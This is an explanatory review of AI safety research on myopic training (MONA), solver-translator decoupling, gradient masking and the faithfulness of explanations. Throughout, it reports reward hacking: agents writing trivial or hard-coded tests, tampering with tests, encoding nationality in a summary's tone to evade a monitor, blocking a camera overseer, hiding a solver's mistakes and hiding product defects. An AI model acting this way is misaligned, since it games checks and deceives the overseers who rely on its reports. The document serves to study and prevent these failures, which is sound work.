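In the first environment, which resembles the example above, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a Python problem. Another copy graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all its tests used a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's code sorted the list.

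The second environment involved loan applications. The model summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

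The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, though the teacher's income barely exceeded expenses, but warned of an "extremely low margin" for an otherwise identical English applicant. The monitor almost never objected. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

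The monitor probably did not cause this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that the model tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole, but a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The designer wants only one box in the hole. The ordinary agent blocks the camera with one box and then pushes in both.

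| Environment | Training | Measured reward | Result by the designer's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Ordinary | Higher | Code passes fewer hidden tests |
| Tests and code | MONA | Lower | Code passes more hidden tests |
| Loans | Ordinary | Close to 1 | Decisions depend on nationality |
| Loans | MONA | About 0.4 | Decisions do not depend on nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Ordinary | About 2 | 0 |
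| Camera Dropbox | MONA | About 1 | 1 |

Farquhar and colleagues plot the scores for tests and code but don't give exact numbers. The Camera Dropbox scores are for a completed run and leave out a small penalty for each move. The designer's score subtracts a point for the second box.

The results show that cutting off later rewards can remove a hack. They don't show how often ordinary training would produce one, because the researchers built these environments to make hacking easy to observe. The researchers also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders tried collusion but settled on honest bidding, the same result as with MONA.

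The Camera Dropbox overseer was unusually well informed, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. But they did show that MONA changes which actions training rewards, as well as which ones the agent happens to try. When they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, it stopped blocking it after training with MONA.

### Plans the overseer can follow

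An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. It gets approval for preparing for a later step, as long as the overseer sees why the preparation is useful. If it finds an obscure preparation whose benefit would come ten steps later, training gives it no credit for that benefit, and the preparation probably takes effort that a more obviously useful action would not.

The agent can also do better than the overseer, because people can often recognise a good idea that they would not have had. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. An agent that always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval will earn at least as much as the expert, on average. For example, if the expert would have chosen a route worth 6 but could earn 8 after a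 different first move, the agent makes that move.

A designer who rewards explainable actions gives up any good strategy that the overseer cannot appreciate. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn.

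Filan (2025) is less sure in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the researchers. Filan recalls that Lee thought hard about the move and that commentators began to understand it. People understand some of the program's other innovations only after looking about ten moves ahead. Lindner replies that a team of experts debating each move might approve more of these moves. Filan proposes training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. This would help quantify the loss, which people have so far judged by intuition.

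### Gaming the approval

Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good. A chatbot can get approval in a single reply by flattering the user. In the coding environment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed each test input with its expected output, which passes the tests without solving the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this and argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch, because one step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer and fewer chances to reach situations that no person has experience judging. A penalty for long programs was enough to remove any gain in reward from the listed answers. Their general advice is to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. This is hard with a very capable agent, because nobody knows how much damage it could do in one step.

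Filan also asks why the MONA agent avoided trivial tests, since a grader that checked only correctness would score a correct trivial test as highly as a comprehensive one. Lindner answers that the grader seems to have slightly favoured comprehensive tests, much as a person would find ten copies of one test odd. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA therefore seems to need an overseer who finds the first step of the hack at least slightly worse than the alternative, though the overseer doesn't need to be able to detect the hack.

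### When the overseer's limits become the agent's

An overseer who misjudges the future passes the mistake on to the agent. Filan describes Richard Ngo's argument about an AI writing a book. A reader approves of the opening paragraph after imagining the finished book selling well, without realising that the book will be propaganda. The agent then earns approval for the first step of a bad plan, even though training doesn't take later steps into account.

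Lindner agrees that such a policy could earn the most approval possible, but thinks training is unlikely to find it. The overseer would have to foresee the good result but miss the bad route to it. Filan describes a case where that seems plausible, in which the agent sets up a company or program to pursue a target, and the overseer can tell that the company or program will reach the target but not how. Lindner concedes that approval in this case reintroduces the outcome reward, and has no general method for preventing this.

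Farquhar and colleagues tested this problem directly in the loan environment by replacing the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the fixed model responded to that signal. Short-sighted training did not prevent this once approval depended on outcomes.

The researchers therefore rank ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

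1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

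The main language-model experiments used the second option. Options further down the list let the agent learn more strategies that the overseer would not have understood, including both brilliant ones and hacks.

### Learned approval and newer agents

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data released with the original study and tried replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one. In the released data, ordinary training produced the camera hack 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA produced no hacks and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat the full training runs, so the check confirms the reported figures but is not an independent replication.

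Heath's learned overseer combined two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking. The best agent trained with it never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to hack, so longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the hack. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking, whereas MONA is attractive because it is meant to work without requiring the overseer to recognise the hack.

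In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice hacks and correct the reward. That advice looks weaker now. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often write fixed answers to the tests that check their work or tamper with the tests, sometimes against explicit instructions. However, an agent can write in a fixed answer in one step, and MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, so the case for using it depends on how many of these hacks need preparation.

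### Telling a useful restriction from a wasteful one

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on whether the excluded actions were good by the designer's true aim or only by the measured reward. The fall in measured reward doesn't distinguish between these cases. Excluding the trivial tests was useful because they scored well but led to broken code. It is also useful when a coding model stops gaming its tests. But excluding Move 37 would be wasteful, because the score in Go is exactly what the players want.

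A designer may want something narrower than accuracy. In the loan data, the ordinary agent's extra decisions were correct according to the labels, and the restriction was useful only because the designer did not want nationality to count. A designer who cared only about matching the labels would consider the restriction wasteful.

Before training, the designer has to judge a whole class of strategies that score highly and that the overseer does not understand. Suppose a share p of them exploit a mistake in the reward and each does harm h, while the rest are real improvements worth g each. If the agent is equally likely to learn any of them, excluding the class pays when

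p × h > (1 − p) × g.

If an exploit does 20 times as much harm as an improvement does good, excluding hard-to-explain strategies is worthwhile once more than about 5% of them are exploits. If the harm and the benefit are equal, it is worthwhile only when more than half are exploits. In Go, none are exploits, so excluding them is never worthwhile.

After training, the designer can compare the restricted agent with an ordinary one on a measure that neither trained on, such as the hidden tests. If the restricted agent has a lower measured reward but does better on this measure, the restriction was useful. If it does worse on both, the restriction has reduced real performance, as when the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' prover fell, and the designer has to decide whether being able to check the answers justifies the loss. The comparison requires a measure that the designer trusts more than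 the reward. There may be no such measure in the situations for which Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA, where people cannot recognise a bad outcome, and the designer would have to estimate p from easier tasks.

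## Can the explanation be rewarded without touching the choice?

When the task reward already measures what the designer wants, a shift toward more explainable choices is simply a loss. The designer would then prefer decoupling, which means training the agent so that the explanation bonus cannot influence its choice of action. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to write it up. They hoped this would recover accuracy and avoid putting pressure on a model's reasoning, since such pressure could encourage the model to hide its intentions.

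### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built such a system for grade-school mathematics. They trained a solver on the task reward alone, with 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and froze its weights. They then used an explanation bonus to train a second model, the translator, which rewrites the solver's solutions. The bonus could not change the solver's answers because the solver's weights were already frozen.

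The translator plays two roles. The faithful translator receives a problem and the solver's solution, and earns reward for a convincing text that ends with the solver's answer. "Faithful" here means only that the final answers match. The sneaky translator earns reward for a convincing text with a wrong answer. It also receives the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. A smaller verifier scores each text for how likely its answer is to be correct.

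Kim and Lee trained the translator and the verifier in turn for eight rounds, on separate sets of 8,000 problems with 16 solver solutions per problem. As in the original prover-verifier game, only the verifier's collection of examples carried over between rounds. Each round's texts counted twice as much as those from the round before.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee prove a theorem about the equilibria of this game, in which the verifier again commits to its scores first. They assume that the faithful translator always gets a higher reward for keeping the solver's answer than for changing it, and that more convincing texts get higher rewards. At any equilibrium, the faithful translator keeps every answer, and the verifier gives full marks to that translator's correct texts and zero to every incorrect text. Conversely, any faithful translator and verifier that behave this way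 form an equilibrium with some sneaky translator.

The proof is mostly the same as the one for the original game. A verifier that recognised every correct answer would make no errors, so the verifier at an equilibrium makes none either. It therefore gives correct translations full marks and leaves the sneaky translator no incorrect text to exploit. The new step is to show that a faithful translator that changed an answer could earn more by keeping it.

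Unlike the theorem for the original game, this one does not require the answers to be correct. If the solver is right 57% of the time, an ideal verifier would accept 57% of the translations and reject the rest. The system would be as accurate as the solver, and the reader would know which answers to distrust.

However, the theorem does not guarantee clarity. It allows a verifier that already has every answer and can judge a text by its last line, so a translator that wrote only "168" could satisfy all the conditions. In practice, the pressure to write clearly comes from the verifier's limits, because a small model cannot look up the answers and has to rely partly on the text.

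### What the translator learns when the solver is wrong

The reward that Kim and Lee used in training differs from the one in the theorem. For each solver solution, the translator wrote four versions in the same role. They rescaled the verifier's scores for the four versions to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The faithful translator then earned:

| Translation | Solver is right | Solver is wrong |
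|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, scores 1 above average | 1 | −1 |
| Keeps the answer, scores 0.1 above average | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Keeps the answer, scores average or below | −2 | −2 |
| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the translator gets the most reward for being slightly more convincing than its own average. It loses reward for being much more convincing, but never as much as for being less convincing than average. With four versions, a rescaled score cannot exceed about 1.7, so the translator loses less than 2 for even the most persuasive defence of a wrong answer.

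Suppose the solver has added two numbers incorrectly. Two of the translator's four versions show the bad sum, and the verifier gives them low scores. The other two skip over it and score higher. After rescaling, the scores are about −1 for the versions that show the mistake and 1 for the other two, so the first pair earns −2 and the second −1. Training therefore makes the translator more likely to hide the mistake.

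The translator doesn't receive any signal about whether the solver is right. If it cannot tell, and the solver is right with probability p, a text that scores v above average earns

p × v − (1 − p) × v = (2p − 1)v

on average. When p is 0.57, this is 0.14v. Becoming more convincing therefore adds little once a text is above average, while slipping to the average or below loses about 2 points. The main lesson for the translator is to avoid looking weak, whether or not the answer is right. Even a translator that can tell the solver is wrong has no good way to reveal it, since correcting the answer earns −2 and exposing the mistake usually does too.

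The verifier partly counteracts this because it trains on wrong texts from both the faithful and the sneaky translator. A designer could also reward the translator for low scores whenever the solver is wrong, which would give the translator a reason to expose mistakes it recognises. Both methods need an answer key for training.

### How much the result shows

Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 new problems:

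| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One prover, trained for both aims | 22.3% |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, and translation lowered accuracy by the equivalent of one problem. The result shows that a model can learn to write more convincing texts without changing the answers. But keeping the answer was easy, because the prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. Any text that ended with that answer would have counted as agreement.

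Kim and Lee did not run a human study to test whether the translations are easier to check. They report that the texts generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. With a verifier a third of the size, the texts improved little.

The paper prints sample texts for one problem, which asks how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. The trained solver writes out every step: 42 books yesterday, 3 × 42 = 126 today, and 42 + 126 = 168 altogether. The faithful translator's text from the eighth round gives 42 and 126, then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's text from that round has the same two steps but answers 126. To tell which answer is correct, a reader has to notice the missing addition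 and do it. The solver's own solution was easier to check than the faithful translation here, but one sample cannot show how common this is.

The sample also suggests that the experiment did not test the hardest case, translating a solution that people cannot understand. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-trained model eventually wrote such solutions, but this solver's solution was already clear. A translator would have to understand the unclear solution or find a new proof of the same answer, and it might be unable to do either if the solver is much more capable.

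The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% also does not measure the benefit of separating the two rewards, because the translator started from a finished solution, while the single prover had no space to work one out before writing. A fairer comparison would let the single prover reason privately and show the verifier only its final text. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics model worked this way and lost less than 5 points of peak accuracy, although its reward came from a judge that did not have the answers. Much of the gap might therefore disappear even if one model still trained on both rewards. All the models were small, so larger ones might behave differently.

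### How the bonus can return after training

Even with a frozen solver, explainability can influence which answers people use, for example when an overseer acts only on solutions that the verifier accepts. The compressed method is right 80% of the time and has half of its correct solutions accepted, while the textbook method is right 70% of the time and has 90% of its correct solutions accepted. If the solver uses each method half the time and the verifier rejects every wrong solution, 61% of the accepted solutions come from the textbook method. The system as a whole therefore favours the method that is easier to explain. If the developer later trains the solver on the accepted solutions, the solver will learn to favour that method too.

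This kind of selection may be worthwhile, since it also removes wrong answers. But a designer who wants the choice to stay the same should use the verifier's score only to warn the reader, and keep it out of the solver's training data.

### Giving each reward its own part of the text

Running two models takes more computing power, so a designer may prefer to separate the rewards within one model. Reinforcement learning algorithms calculate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights so that well-rewarded text becomes more likely. Each token contributes to the gradient. Gradient masking leaves out the contributions of some tokens, so that a reward acts directly only on the part of the text the designer intended.

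Anwar and colleagues use gradient masking when they train a model to write reasoning that is informative about its output. The reward for informative reasoning adjusts only the reasoning tokens, while a penalty for responding differently to the same reasoning adjusts only the output tokens. Without the mask, training could also make an output more likely just because the reasoning made it easy to predict.

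The bonus can still affect the output because the model reads its own reasoning before it acts. In one of Anwar and colleagues' coding experiments, the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6% despite the mask, mostly because the model wrote different reasoning. This was a success for them because they wanted to allow shifts away from bad behaviour, but it would be a failure for a designer who wants to keep the choice fixed.

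That designer could have the model act first and explain afterwards, and apply the bonus only to the explanation. A mask can keep the action's tokens from contributing to an adjustment, but the two parts share weights, so the adjustment can still change how the model chooses. For instance, a bonus that makes the model better at discussing price might also make price matter more in its next choice. The drift in Guo and colleagues' experiment shows that this could happen.

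A bonus can also be defined so that it depends on the choice. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for mentioning an inserted word or phrase exactly when it had changed their answer. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is inserted, the model might answer instead that Jordan wants to take credit. It then earns the reward only if its explanation mentions the secrecy. Training raised the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation from near zero to as much as 0.664.

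A model can earn this reward either by reporting what influenced it or by ceasing to be influenced. A model that ignored every insertion and never mentioned one would earn full reward on every question. Cheah and colleagues' correlation measure would reveal this, because it is zero for a model that never mentions insertions. A designer can block the second way by masking the answer tokens, so that the reward can affect answers only through the shared weights, or by recording the influences once before training. But if the answers then drift, the recorded influences no longer describe the current model.

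### Limiting how much the behaviour may change

A penalty for changes in behaviour works against more causes of change than a mask does, because it applies whatever the cause. But the agent can still change its behaviour when the bonus is larger than the penalty. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a penalty for departing from the original answers reduced the drift but did not stop it.

Anwar and colleagues set a limit on how much the output may change after a given chain of thought. A controller raises the weight of the penalty on this change when the model exceeds the limit and lowers it when the model is below the limit. They tested this on a customer-support model that had learned to hide product defects. Its rate of denying defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5% with the limit and to zero without it, so over half of the change in behaviour still happened with the limit. Here the limit slowed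 an improvement, because it applies to good and bad changes alike.

To check whether the choice has changed, a designer should compare the model's answers to the same problems before and after training, because accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change.

### Grading only the final explanation

In another common design, the model reasons privately, chooses an action and then explains it, and the grader reads only the explanation.

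The reward still affects the model's reasoning when the grader can't see it. Unless the designer also uses a mask, a good score makes everything the model wrote more likely, including the reasoning and the action. If one line of reasoning tends to lead to actions that are easy to explain, the model learns to reason that way more often. The total reward is the same as when the grader reads everything, except that the reasoning no longer earns its own score. The switching weight therefore still applies.

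Korbak and colleagues identify two further ways that training can affect reasoning that isn't graded. Training a model to produce outputs that look good can change its reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both. And if human raters see the reasoning, it can affect which outputs they prefer. A reward model trained on their preferences may pass on this effect even if its input never includes the reasoning.

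The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues in which training on outputs alone led a model to obscure its reasoning, including on tasks it had not trained on. Hiding the reasoning from the grader seemed to work in Google's small training run, but DeepSeek's R1 got worse at competitive programming even though the grader read only its summary.

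Most of these tests measured the reasoning, not the choice of action. To measure the effect on actions, a researcher could train two copies of a model with the same bonus for the final explanation. In one copy, a mask would limit the bonus to the explanation tokens. If only the unmasked copy switched to actions that were easier to explain, the bonus on the earlier text would be the cause. If both switched, shared weights would be the likely cause.

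### When the explanation is the product

Separation is impossible in some tasks. A mathematical proof has no final answer that a solver could hand to a translator, because the text is itself the result. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of its own proof. Its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

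where the proof score is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small gaps and 0 for a flawed one. The self-assessment scores well if it predicts the proof score accurately and the problems it lists are real.

With these weights, a complete proof earns at least 0.76 even if its self-assessment is worthless, while a proof with gaps earns at most 0.62. The model might still choose a less reliable method when it can judge the result more accurately, but only if the average proof score falls by less than 0.24 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.32. With a large search over candidate proofs, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Shao and colleagues do not compare this model with one trained on proof scores alone, so the effect of the self-assessment on the proofs is unknown.

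The researchers did make such a comparison for the verifier that scores the proofs. The verifier lists a proof's problems and then gives a score. When the reward depended only on the score, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the problems. The researchers therefore trained another model to rate whether the listed problems were real, and multiplied the original reward by that rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though this may overstate the improvement because the same model supplied both the ratings and the reward. Rewarding the explanation together with the score caused no measured loss of scoring accuracy. Multiplying probably helped, because a verifier that gives a flawed proof full marks earns nothing, however good its analysis is.

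### Justifying an answer without revealing its origin

The main objection to a separate explainer is that it may justify an answer without showing why the solver chose it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if its reasoning is part of what causes the action, and behaviourally faithful as long as its reasoning fits the action in ways an observer can check from the text. Training directly for mechanistic faithfulness is generally impractical, because testing it means altering the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes.

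A translator cannot be mechanistically faithful, because it writes its text after the solver has chosen the answer. Designers can safely reward an explanation without changing the choice only if the explanation has no influence on the choice, in which case it can only be a report. A bonus on an explanation that helps cause the choice can change the choice too.

According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose the solver found the library's total through a habit of adding the last two numbers it had calculated, but the translator explains that the total is the sum of all the days. Both methods give 168. If the library had also lent 20 books on an earlier day, an observer relying on the explanation would expect 188, but the solver would still answer 168. The translation counts as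 faithful in Kim and Lee's sense, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict the solver.

Some explainers have a harder task than Kim and Lee's. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains a separate model to explain other agents' decisions, and leaves the decision out of the prompt so that the model cannot simply restate it. The model has to find reasons in the situation that point to the decision, though these may not be the agent's own reasons.

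Kirchner and colleagues' distinction between legibility and explainability suggests the reply that a reader can check an answer without knowing where it came from. This reply is convincing when a problem has one correct answer and a reliable way to check it.

This approach is weaker when the check only judges how convincing the text is. A raw solution often contains signs of trouble, such as contradictions or abandoned attempts, and rewarding a translator for making the solution look strong encourages it to remove them. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that some correct answers are hard to justify in words. For example, people recognise faces easily but struggle to say how. A translator asked to justify such an answer may have to invent reasons.

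The reply also fails when the reason for a decision affects whether it is acceptable. A lender's model might reject an applicant because of nationality, and a translator could explain the rejection by saying that the applicant's income barely exceeds expenses. Even if this is true, the applicant would be contesting the wrong reason. An earlier method, MARIO, rewards explanations that lead an outside judge to the correct answer. Cheah and colleagues criticise it on similar grounds, arguing that this reward can suppress any mention of the model's biases.

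Many tasks also have several acceptable answers. Given ten programs that all pass the tests, a coding agent may pick the one with a security flaw it can use later. A translator can truthfully show that the program passes, but the reader would need to know why the agent preferred it to the other nine, and can't learn that by checking the program against the tests.

For tasks like these, a designer could freeze the solver and reward the translator for helping an observer predict how the solver's answer changes when someone alters the question, rather than for convincing a verifier. Cheah and colleagues use a similar reward for a model that explains itself. Because the solver would be frozen, the translator could not earn the reward by changing the solver's answers, and the recorded influences would not go out of date. The lender's translator would earn more for mentioning nationality, provided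 the designer tested applications that differed only in nationality.
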